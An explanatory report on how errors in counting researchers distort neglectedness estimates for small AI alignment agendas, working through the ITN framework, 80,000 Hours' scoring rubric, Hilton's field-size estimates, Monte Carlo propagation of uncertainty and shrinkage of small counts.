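# How errors in counting alignment researchers change estimates of which agendas are neglected

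## Why a small headcount makes neglectedness hard to estimate

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. It consists of many agendas, which are lines of research with shared methods or aims, often pursued at several organisations. A few agendas have a hundred or more researchers, but many have between one and ten.

Funders and researchers choosing between agendas want to know each agenda's marginal value, or how much good one more researcher would do there. One common clue is neglectedness, or how little effort the agenda already receives. The usual measure is 1/N, where N is the agenda's headcount in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one.

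If neglectedness is measured as one divided by the number of researchers, missing a few people changes the estimate much more for a small agenda than for a large one. Suppose a list shows three researchers and its compiler has missed three more. Counting them halves the agenda's neglectedness, from 1/3 to 1/6. If the list shows 300 researchers and three are missing, counting them lowers neglectedness by only about 1%, from 1/300 to 1/303. In general, if the list shows N people and omits m, the true neglectedness is N/(N + m) times the listed value.

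Both large and small headcounts occur in practice. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists the organisations working on AI safety and estimates the FTEs at each. The technical total was about 600 FTEs in September 2025, compared with an estimate of about 300 in 2022. Several of the list's categories contain only one small organisation or one person. The table applies the same hypothetical error, three missed people, to some of the categories (own calculation from McAleese's counts).

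| Category | FTEs listed | 1/N | 1/N with three more people | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety (safety of AI that works like a human brain) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Value learning (getting AI systems to learn what people value) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes out) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 43% |
| Evals (tests of what models can do and how they behave) | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 | 3% |
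| Whole technical field in 2022 | 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 1% |

### Where the division by headcount comes from

The practice is part of the ITN framework, a general method for choosing between world problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky first developed the method around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours based its own version on his.

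The fullest statement is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that solving the problem would do. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem gets now. Written as ratios, they multiply like this:

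good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person)

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in effort cancels in the same way between the second and third ratios. This leaves the good done per extra person, which is the marginal value. Cotton-Barratt (2016) conceded in a talk that the factorisation is "mathematically trivial", but argued that people can interpret and measure the pieces more easily than the whole.

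The headcount enters through the third ratio. One person joining N others raises effort by a fraction 1/N, which is 33% if N is 3 and 0.33% if N is 300. This is arithmetic and involves no theory of how research works, so Fin Moorhouse describes the bare decomposition as assumption-free in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024). An assumption enters only when someone compares two agendas by 1/N alone, or one agenda under two values of N, and assumes the other two factors stay the same.

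Under logarithmic returns they do stay the same. This is the assumption that each doubling of effort yields the same progress, whether from two people to four or from 200 to 400. Write progress as k ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant for how readily the problem yields. One more person then adds

k ln(N + 1) − k ln N = k ln(1 + 1/N) ≈ k/N

so marginal value is proportional to 1/N. The approximation in the last step is loose for the smallest agendas. It overstates the contribution of one more person by 44% when N is 1, by 16% when N is 3 and by 5% when N is 10 (own calculation). Set beside the counting errors in the table, that is tolerable.

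Cotton-Barratt models a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between a problem's difficulty and the value of solving it. If people solve the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort produces about as much value as the last. As some evidence for this pattern, he notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources going into drug research grew exponentially. He also expects the approximation to fail near the beginning of a field, which is where most small agendas are. The possibility that returns follow a different curve is one reason for the view that nobody should divide by headcount at all.

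Thomas Kwa, in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), takes as a baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. If we treat that as solving 10% of the problem and assume logarithmic returns, the share solved is k times the natural log of the factor by which effort grows, where k is 10%/ln 2, or about 14%. A researcher who joins three others then solves 4.2% of the problem, and one who joins six others solves 2.2% (own calculation). Missing three of the six would therefore nearly double the newcomer's estimated value.

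The size of the error depends on where the solvability figure came from. Suppose an estimator who believes N is 3 works out what three extra researchers would achieve, instead of borrowing a standard 10% per doubling, and gets that right. With six people already at work, the answer is 5.8% of the problem. Using 5.8% and the wrong N in the formula gives 2.4% for one more person, close to the true 2.2% (own calculation, same assumptions). The undercount makes the agenda look more neglected, but it also makes a "doubling" smaller, so the agenda looks less solvable, and the two errors nearly cancel. 80,000 Hours relies on a similar cancellation when it counts only direct effort, meaning the work of people who consciously aim at the problem, and includes what others contribute by accident in solvability. In practice, an estimator with twenty agendas to compare will probably use one rule of thumb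 for solvability throughout, and then nothing offsets the error in N.

It is also unclear what N should measure. Cotton-Barratt's first derivation divides by all the resources spent on a problem so far. A second version, for problems whose funding grows at a steady exponential rate, divides by the current year's resources, which today's headcount approximates. The two versions differ only by a constant factor if the agendas being compared have grown at the same rate. At 21% a year, the rate McAleese fits to technical FTEs, total effort to date is about 5.8 times the current year's (own calculation from Cotton-Barratt's formula). But tiny agendas seldom grow so smoothly. An agenda whose four researchers started last year has perhaps four person-years of work behind it, and one whose four researchers have worked on it for a decade has forty, yet both get a neglectedness of 1/4 when measured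 by headcount.

### The same error on a points scale

Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale on which two more points mean ten times as much. The scores then add where the raw factors would multiply. For neglectedness the rubric has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. In the staff column, a problem with one full-time worker or fewer scores 12, one with 10 workers scores 10, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6. All of these rows fit a single formula (own restatement of the rubric, for N of 1 or more):

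score = 12 − 2 log₁₀ N

A tenfold counting error changes a neglectedness score by 2 points, a threefold error by about 0.95 and a twofold error by 0.6. Adding three missed people to the count lowers the score of an agenda with three known researchers from 11.0 to 10.4, but lowers the score of a field of 300 only from 7.05 to 7.04.

A twofold error shifts the score by six-tenths of a point, which is mostly harmless for the comparisons the rubric was designed for. 80,000 Hours' own example compares global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which receives under $100 million. That gap is more than a thousandfold, or over 6 points. Alignment agendas with one to ten people, however, all lie within 2 points of one another, so a twofold error covers nearly a third of the range in which they can differ. 80,000 Hours has its own rule for how big a difference in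 total score must be before it can be trusted, and the view that rough counts are good enough draws on that rule.

The rubric is useful here because it makes the effect of an error easy to see, but it doesn't describe how 80,000 Hours ranks problems today. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a member of its staff explained that no formula combines the inputs and that the rankings are ultimately judgement calls.

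### Agendas with nobody on the list

The calculation fails at N = 0, because 1/0 and the logarithm of zero are undefined, as is the percentage increase when one person joins an agenda that nobody works on. Participants in the discussion under *A cause can be too neglected*, an essay about overlooked animal-welfare causes such as baitfish, wrote that for a totally new cause the percentage increase is infinite "and the model breaks". The staff rubric avoids the problem by giving 12 points to "1 or less", which gives an agenda with no workers the same score as one with a single full-time worker.

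The first person to work on an agenda has to build up the knowledge from scratch, without mentors, and persuade funders to care about something they have never heard of. The essay gives this as a practical reason to doubt that an empty agenda is the best place in the field to go, as 1/N taken literally would imply. In an extreme case, a commenter on Kwa's essay looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation to fund.

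Many agendas counted as having zero researchers probably have someone working on them. 80,000 Hours assumes a minimum of spending on every problem because even obscure problems usually attract somebody. On a list of alignment researchers, that may well be a person who gives the agenda one day a week. The agenda then has 0.2 FTE and a neglectedness of 5, five times that of an agenda with one full-time researcher. If the person really gives it two days, the figure falls to 2.5. When an agenda has less than one FTE, a guess about how a single person spends the week can affect the estimate more than all the other names on the list.

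### Sampling error and list error

Small samples are also unreliable, but for a reason that mostly does not apply to these counts. Who ends up in a sample depends on chance, which matters less as the sample grows. Cotton-Barratt remarks that measuring five people is not a bad way to find out roughly how tall people are. If heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the average of five random people will typically be off by 7/√5, or about 3 cm, and the average of 500 by 0.3 cm (own calculation). Similarly, someone who surveys a small random share of a field and finds N people on an agenda faces a relative error of about 1/√N, which is 58% for three people and 6% for 300.

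A list like McAleese's is meant to name every organisation. A complete list has no sampling error, even for a count as small as three, and 1/√N does not describe the error in an incomplete one. McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A second compiler who searched the same way would tend to miss the same people, so averaging the two lists would not help much.

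Coverage errors occur when a count misses people or counts them twice. Readers of McAleese's analysis named Chinese research institutes, university programmes in "responsible AI", and academics who work on safety without calling it that as likely gaps. Apart Research also appears twice in the list, with 10 FTEs and with 40. If the smaller entry is a duplicate, it inflates the total of 645 by less than 2%, but ten extra FTEs in an agenda that really has ten would halve its apparent neglectedness.

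A list that includes every researcher can still contain classification errors, which put people under the wrong agenda. McAleese gives each organisation one category, so all 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and all 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous. If three of Anthropic's 40 work on value learning, moving them there would double the count for value learning but reduce the 122 FTEs under interpretability by only about 2% (own calculation; the three are hypothetical).

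Part-time work also makes researchers hard to count, because websites list staff but seldom show how they divide their time. McAleese's companion list of policy and governance groups gives 25 FTEs for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A member of the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the count to about six. McAleese answered that the shares were guesses and that some might be too high.

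Some people who use these counts accept a rough number, because differences between problems are often so large that even a poor measure is enough to rank them correctly. Others still divide by headcount but use a range instead of a single figure, and carry that range through to the result. A third group skips the division and estimates directly what one more researcher would get done.

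## The view that rough counts are good enough

The best-documented case for accepting a rough count comes from Benjamin Hilton, who made two for 80,000 Hours. In August 2022, Hilton estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. Hilton gave a 90% chance that the true number was between about 100 and 1,500. In January 2023, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton raised the estimate to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000, and explained why there was little point in counting any longer.

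Both figures are out of date. Later counts are larger, and 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. But Hilton's reasons for stopping would apply equally to a new count.

### How Hilton arrived at 400

Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance. Hilton excluded people still training for such work, engineers building general AI systems that safety researchers might use, and people working on related problems such as conflict between great powers.

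Hilton then estimated the number in three ways. One was to judge how many FTEs at each organisation fitted the definition, using AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff. Another was to adapt Stephen McAleese's 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, by moving a few organisations between categories.

The remaining method came from Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which tries to include academics whose work helps with safety even if they don't call it that. Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by guesses at how much of their work is relevant. Hilton adjusted the guesses to fit the narrower question and added academics outside computer science. Because the starting number is so large, a small change in the guesses changes the result a lot.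 If 0.1% of the work of 90,000 academics counts, the result is 90 FTEs, and if 1% counts, it is 900 (own calculation). This is probably why this method gives a much wider interval for technical safety than the other two.

| Method | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Both means added (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
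| Leech's method | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |

Hilton combined the three by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. One large value raises a geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average. The result is about 312 technical FTEs and 107 in governance and strategy, or 419 together (own calculation). Hilton published this as around 400, about three quarters of them technical.

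Hilton also combined the intervals, treating each estimate as roughly lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve). How much three methods improve on one depends on whether they err in the same way. The combined interval for the whole field would run from about 250 to 650 if their errors were independent, and from about 150 to 1,080 if all the errors moved together (own calculation from the intervals in the table, assuming lognormal distributions). The published range of 200 to 1,000 lies between the two, which seems reasonable because the methods are not fully independent. Leech also drew on AI Watch, among other lists, and all three methods depend on Hilton's own judgement of what counts.

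### Why Hilton stopped after two days

The estimate of 400 took about two days of work, and the earlier estimate of 300 took three or four hours. Hilton guessed that more work would not improve the estimate enough to affect a decision.

An increase from 300 to 400 is proportionally large, but a field of 400 people is still highly neglected, and Hilton did not think the difference mattered much for any decision. The difference is worth a quarter of a point on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale (own calculation). The organisation seems to treat the two numbers as interchangeable. *Loss of control* still gives about 300 for 2022, although Hilton had replaced that figure and said the increase reflected a better estimate rather than growth in the field.

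Hilton also thought that the errors in the data were large and hard to reduce with more work. AI Watch may lack some organisations, count some people twice or include people who have left the field. Rereading the database more carefully will not reveal the missing organisations.

A longer search would also leave judgement calls unresolved. It could establish that a safety organisation employs five operations staff, but not whether they belong in the count. Hilton's interval covers doubt about the definition as well as the facts, because "working directly" can plausibly be defined in different ways. The choice of definition can change the count greatly, although Hilton, in a comment on the 2022 profile, had expected such ambiguities to matter much less than errors in the data. Hilton estimated a further 770 FTEs in complementary roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357, and including them would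 nearly triple the total.

Hilton's second count led to the same conclusion as the first, but it was considerably more precise if we take Hilton's intervals at face value. After a few hours of work, the top of the interval was 15 times the bottom, and after two days it was five times the bottom. These intervals are only Hilton's opinion of the error, however.

Leech had come to a similar view from the opposite starting point. Leech argues that academics add so much relevant work that AI safety is less neglected than people had assumed. But Leech's answer to whether this changes the priority of the cause is "Probably not", because the field would still be tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable.

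An arithmetic error in Hilton's 2022 profile shows that a conclusion of this sort can hold despite a large mistake. Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020, and wrote that even $1 billion a year spent on advancing AI would be around 100 times as much. The correct figure is 20 times as much (own calculation). Even after correcting this fivefold error, far more money goes into advancing AI than into making it safe.

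### The margin of safety in the scores

80,000 Hours argues that problems differ so much that even inaccurate measurements could guide people better than intuition alone. It also has rules to stop its staff from reading too much into the scores.

80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" that one problem is more effective to work on than another if its total score is at least 4 points higher, which is a hundredfold difference. A difference of 3 or less looks more like a close call. The threshold is high because each score is imprecise and adding three of them increases the uncertainty. The scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours doubts that the real gap is that wide.

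Unless it has done a comprehensive search, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year is spent on any problem, which also limits how neglected a problem can look. Spending of $1 million scores 10 for neglectedness, the same as ten full-time workers. When the spending and staff scores differ, the lower one counts. An agenda with one known researcher would score 12 on staff, but the assumed $1 million brings it down to 10.

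### The verdict on the whole field

For AI safety as a whole, Hilton's argument holds up well. A field of 200 people scores 7.4 for neglectedness and a field of 1,000 scores 6.0, so the 90% interval covers 1.4 points (own calculation). The wider interval from 2022, 100 to 1,500 people, covers only 2.4 points. The count would have to rise from 400 to 40,000 people to lower the score by 4 points.

The gap between fields is much larger than this. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year. The neglectedness score falls to zero at $100 billion, so climate change scores zero. AI safety leads by 6.0 points if 1,000 people work on it and by 7.4 if 200 do (own calculation). With 3,000 people, in line with the more recent estimates, it still leads by 5. AI safety is therefore much more neglected than climate change,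 but which problem deserves priority also depends on their scale and solvability.

A reader of Hilton's post wanted more than a verdict of "neglected" and asked whether the 400 should become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed to be the minimum needed, judging by similar problems in the past. Every number in Hilton's interval is below that, so by this standard too the rough count was good enough when Hilton made it. A count that rough would be less useful today, when the estimates are in the low thousands.

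Defining the field is a more serious difficulty. When 80,000 Hours posted the estimate on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that it discounts many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it includes. Taken to the extreme, this objection would overturn the verdict, because counting all of the roughly 90,000 academics in Leech's model in full would lower the field's score from nearly 7 to about 2 (own calculation).

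Few people would count all academic AI research as alignment work. Leech counts only a small share of it as relevant, and treats that share as 80% less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at the problem. A commenter under Leech's essay thought even this was too generous. Another pointed out that it would be odd to deny that animal welfare is neglected because so many academics study animals. Still, including too many adjacent researchers can change whether the field looks neglected, which missing a few dozen safety researchers cannot do.

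### The verdict on single agendas

Hilton's three methods show that a total can be more reliable than its parts. AI Watch and McAleese's count give almost the same number of people for the whole field, 347 and 348. But McAleese's count has 36% more people in technical safety, and AI Watch has 86% more in governance and strategy (own calculation). Some of the agreement must be luck, but we should also expect it if compilers disagree about where people belong, because moving someone between categories changes both parts but not the total. A list of agendas has dozens of categories rather than two, which leaves more room for this kind of disagreement.

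Hilton hoped that the errors would roughly cancel out overall, and across many organisations some of them should. If a compiler's figures for 40 equally large organisations are each typically off by 50%, and the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by about 8% (own calculation). But if an agenda has only one organisation, its total will typically still be off by 50%.

The discussion of McAleese's 2022 count shows how uncertain the figure for one organisation can be. A reader looked up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and found five people on the relevant page. One was already counted under another centre and another did not seem to work on safety, which leaves three. A reply listed 21 research fellows, noted that many of them worked at other organisations, and settled on five as a conservative estimate. Using 21 instead of three would raise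 Hilton's total of 400 by less than 5%, but if the centre were the only organisation working on some agenda, it would multiply that agenda's headcount by seven.

The differences between agendas are also much smaller than those between world problems. Recorded headcounts for alignment agendas run from one to about 200, a range of 4.6 points (own calculation). Two agendas differ by 4 points on headcount alone only if one has at least 100 times as many people as the other, so the smaller one can have no more than two. McAleese's 2025 list has 16 categories, excluding the miscellaneous one, and only four of the 120 possible pairs differ by at least 4 points. These pairs match interpretability and evals with brain-like AGI safety and provably safe AI, which have one FTE each (own calculation).

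With the $1 million floor, even those four pairs become close calls. Every agenda with ten people or fewer scores 10, and an agenda with 200 scores 7.4, so no two agendas can differ by more than 2.6 points (own calculation). Miscounting one of the smallest agendas has no effect on its score, as long as the true number is ten or fewer.

Whether the floor should apply to alignment agendas is debatable, because 80,000 Hours drops it after a comprehensive search. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, draws on a search of every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. A search that wide makes an unknown group with $1 million a year less likely. But each entry got only about two hours of work, which is not long to find out how many people are behind it and how they divide their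 time.

80,000 Hours also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one. Without the floor, splitting an agenda of 20 researchers into four agendas of five raises the neglectedness score of each part by 1.2 points (own calculation). This gain is misleading unless the scorer also lowers the scale score of each part, since solving a quarter of the problem does less good than solving all of it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to assess scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem. This is easy to get wrong because agendas rarely have agreed boundaries.

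80,000 Hours wrote the 4-point rule for summed scores, so applying it to headcount alone is stricter than they intended. Two agendas with the same number of researchers could still differ by 4 points because one is far more solvable. A supporter of rough counts could reasonably conclude that people choosing between agendas should spend their time on solvability rather than headcount.

Rough counts are good enough when the other scores decide the ranking on their own, but sometimes the lead depends partly on the headcount. Suppose two agendas have equal scale, and doubling the effort would solve 10% of the first and 1% of the second. The first leads by 2 points on solvability. If it has three researchers and the second has 30, it leads by 2 more on neglectedness, and the total of 4 is enough for reasonable confidence. The lead is really 3.4 points if the compiler missed three people on the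 first agenda, and just under 3, a close call, if the compiler missed seven (own calculation, without the floor).

With the floor, the lead is just under 3 from the start, and none of these miscounts changes it. But if the original count was right, the floor makes the first agenda look only three times as neglected as the second, when it is ten times as neglected.

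## The view that the error should be carried through the calculation

Hilton put an interval around the headcount of the whole field and found that every number in it led to the same verdict. That rarely happens with an interval for one small agenda. Some surveys give an agenda's size only as a range, such as 1 to 10 FTEs, so an estimator who wants a single figure has to pick one from the range. The bottom of the range gives a neglectedness of 1, the geometric mean (3.16) gives 0.32 and the midpoint (5.5) gives 0.18. The choice can change the answer more than fivefold, and a reader who sees only "0.18" can't tell that the estimator started from a range.

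A single figure also doesn't show how well the compiler knows it. Two agendas that each have a count of three both get a neglectedness of 1/3, even if one count comes from naming the researchers and asking them how they spend the week and the other is a guess from a website.

The alternative is to treat N as a probability distribution and carry the whole distribution through the division. Rethink Priorities' *MonteCarlo ‘Fermi est.’*, a methods page from a research organisation, describes the general technique. The person making the estimate defines and justifies a probability distribution for every uncertain input, and a computer works out how uncertain the result is, usually by simulation. Leech had already treated effort on AI safety this way in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, using Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program whose cells can hold ranges.

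*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in December 2023 after outside criticism, gives several reasons for carrying the error through the calculation. Readers interpret a phrase like "particularly uncertain" in different ways, and a range is harder to misread. A simulation also shows which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty and are therefore most worth researching further. Finally, having to write down a distribution makes researchers ask whether their best guess is an average or a median, which matters a great deal when N is small.

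### One agenda recorded as 1 to 10 FTEs

If an agenda is recorded as 1 to 10 FTEs and that range is read as a 90% interval, there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 1 and a 5% chance that it is above 10.

A lognormal distribution suits a number like this because it never goes below zero and treats errors as multiples, so N is as likely to be under half its median as over double it. The logs of the two ends of the range are ln 1 = 0 and ln 10 = 2.303. Their midpoint is 1.151, so the median of N is e^1.151, or 3.16 FTEs. The log of N follows a bell curve, which has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of ln N, written σ, is 2.303/(2 × 1.645), or 0.70. Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, does this fitting when a user types "1 to 10".

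The rest is a short program:

```
low, high = 1, 10
mu    = (ln(low) + ln(high)) / 2            # 1.151
sigma = (ln(high) - ln(low)) / (2 * 1.645)  # 0.70

repeat 100,000 times:
    z = random draw from a standard normal distribution
    N = exp(mu + sigma * z)
    store 1/N

report the median, 5th percentile, 95th percentile
and average of the stored values
```

If z is 0, N is 3.16 people and neglectedness, 1/N, is 0.32. A draw one standard deviation higher gives 6.4 people and a 1/N of 0.16, while one standard deviation lower gives 1.6 people and 0.64. Two standard deviations lower, N is 0.78 and 1/N is 1.28. Across all draws, 1/N has a median of 0.32, a 90% interval of 0.10 to 1.00 and an average of 0.40. All figures for this agenda are this report's own calculations and assume the lognormal above unless stated otherwise.

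More draws make the last digit of a simulated result more reliable. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with simulated urns, each holding a random mix of red and green marbles. The program draws one marble from each urn and checks whether it matches the urn's majority colour. The exact probability of a match is 75% (own calculation). The simulation gave 72.7% with 1,000 urns and 74.98% with a million. For the agenda, the average of 1/N will typically be off by 0.01 after 1,000 draws and by 0.001 after 100,000.

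This simple case doesn't need a computer. If N is lognormal then 1/N is too, with the same σ, so the median becomes 1/3.16 and the ends of the interval are inverted and swap places. Simulation becomes useful when several inputs are uncertain or their distributions have awkward shapes. Suppose the agenda's solvability is also known only to within a tenfold range, and the two errors are independent. The 90% interval for the product is then 26-fold. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together would give a hundredfold range, which is too wide because the inputs are seldom both extreme in the same direction.

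### The average of 1/N and one over the average N

The simulated headcounts average 4.04 people, and one over that is 0.25, but the average of 1/N is 0.40. EdoArad (2023), in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, warns people who build cost-effectiveness models about this gap. For example, if an agenda is equally likely to have one researcher or ten, the average headcount is 5.5, and one over that is 0.18. But its neglectedness is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55.

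For a lognormal with median m, the two averages are

average of N = m × exp(σ²/2)

average of 1/N = (1/m) × exp(σ²/2)

The average of N multiplied by the average of 1/N is exp(σ²), so the average of 1/N is exp(σ²) times one over the average N. This factor is 1.63 when σ is 0.70. It grows quickly as the interval widens, and is 1.12 for a range of 1 to 3 and 7.1 for a range of 1 to 100.

Most of the gap comes from draws in which N is small. N is below 2 in about a quarter of draws, and those draws account for just over half of the average of 1/N. The 5% of draws in which N is below 1 account for 17% of it. The result therefore depends heavily on what the person making the estimate believes about the low end of the range, and the table shows how the results change under other assumptions.

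| Assumption about N | Median of 1/N | Average of 1/N | One over average N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 90% between 1 and 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The same, raising draws below 1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| The same, discarding draws below 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Log-uniform, always between 1 and 10 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Log-uniform, 90% between 1 and 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Uniform, always between 1 and 10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

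A log-uniform distribution gives every doubling within its range the same probability, so N is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 4 and 8. Unlike the lognormal, it has no peak, but it gives almost the same averages. A plain uniform distribution makes every whole number of people equally likely, which puts more than half the probability above five people and makes the agenda look much less neglected.

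Setting a minimum of one person removes the most extreme draws. This is justified if the compiler knows that somebody works on the agenda full time, but not if the only known researcher works part-time, because N can then be below 1.

JoshuaBlake, a commenter under EdoArad's post, pointed out that the average of a ratio is infinite or undefined if the denominator has any chance of being zero. The average is also infinite if the denominator is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10 people, even though the probability of drawing exactly zero is nil. The problem is easy to miss in a simulation, which will return a finite number that depends heavily on the smallest draw and varies widely from run to run.

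Using a points scale can lead to the same mistake. In *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, St Jules (2020) warned that averaging logarithmic scores understates the expected value of the underlying quantity. For example, if a quantity has a 90% chance of being 1 million and a 10% chance of being 1 billion, averaging the logs is equivalent to assuming 2 million. The true average is 101 million, which is 3.4 points higher on 80,000 Hours' scale (own calculation). For the agenda with 1 to 10 people, the average neglectedness score is 11.0, while the score for the average of 1/N is 11.2. St Jules advises taking the average before the logarithm.

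### Which average a decision needs

Another commenter under EdoArad's post, Stan Pinsent, posed the question as a choice between two malaria charities. Charity A buys bed nets for $1 each. Charity B will pay either $0.50 or $1.50 per net, with equal probability, so its average price is also $1. A donation of $100 buys 100 nets from A and either 200 or 67 from B, which is 133 on average. Dividing $100 by B's average price would give only 100 nets and miss its advantage over A.

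A researcher who joins an agenda is like the donor with $100. One person joins, whatever N turns out to be, so under logarithmic returns the expected contribution is the average of k/N. The estimator should therefore invert each possible headcount before averaging.

One over the average N is the right figure if a funder instead commits to doubling an agenda, however many people that takes. The progress is always k ln 2, but the funder has to hire N researchers, or 4.04 on average. Over many such agendas, the funder would get k ln 2 divided by 4.04 for each researcher hired. In reply to Pinsent, St Jules described this as the situation of a charity that doesn't know how much it will have to spend to reach a fixed goal.

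Health economists have had the same argument about costs and effects. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, argued for dividing the average cost by the average effect instead of averaging the ratio. Here the cost is one added researcher and the effect is k/N, so their rule also leads to the average of k/N. It does not favour one over the average N, as it might seem to, because N is not the cost of adding a researcher.

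The figure of 0.40 is still too high because it uses the approximation k/N, which is least accurate for the small draws that contribute most to the average. At half a person, 1/N is 2, but the exact ln(1 + 1/N) is 1.10. Averaging the exact expression over the lognormal gives 0.32k, compared with 0.22k from putting the average headcount into it, so the gap between the two methods falls from 63% to 44%. The exact expression also has a finite average, 0.34k, for the uniform distribution from 0 to 10.

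By coincidence, 0.32 is also the median of 1/N. Inverting the geometric mean of the range therefore gives about the right expected value for an agenda with 1 to 10 people, but not for agendas with wider ranges.

### Pulling small counts towards a typical size

People know roughly how large agendas tend to be, but a distribution centred on the recorded count leaves this information out. If most agendas have a dozen or more researchers, a rough count of one is more likely to be too low than too high. Shrinkage uses this information to pull the count towards a typical value.

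In his summary of three papers, published in Gelman's *The shrinkage trilogy* (2020), the statistician Erik van Zwet argues that shrinking noisy estimates reduces bias as well as variance, because such estimates tend to be too large. Statisticians often present shrinkage instead as accepting some bias in return for less variance.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued for the same adjustment to estimates of how much good charities do. His simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by users' reviews. At the time, it treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88 (own calculation).

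A headcount has no number of reviews to go by, so the adjustment has to use the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the formula for GiveWell. He assumed that true values follow a lognormal distribution and that the measurement error does too. Applied to headcounts, the formula is

ln(adjusted N) = w × ln(recorded N) + (1 − w) × ln(typical N), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

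Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in ln N, as before, and τ is the standard deviation of ln N among the true sizes of agendas. If τ is much larger than σ, w is close to 1 and the adjustment barely changes the estimate. The recorded number has little effect on the estimate when σ is much larger than τ.

Amodei illustrated the second case with men's heights, which he took to average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3. A measurement so bad that its error has a standard deviation of 30 inches puts Allan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. The best estimates are then 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob. (His note contains a slip of the kind EdoArad warns about. It describes the lognormal error as having an average of one, when in fact its median is one. The weights are unaffected.)

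For agendas, assume a typical size of 15 people, τ = 1.2 and σ = 0.7. The weight on the recorded count is 1.44/1.93, or 0.75, which leads to these adjustments (own calculation, and the three inputs are illustrative):

| Recorded N | Adjusted N | 1/N before | 1/N after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 62 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

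The adjustment raises a count of one person to two, which halves the agenda's neglectedness. The adjusted count has a 90% interval of 0.7 to 5.4 people. An agenda listed at 0.2 FTE rises to 0.6, and its neglectedness falls from 5 to 1.7.

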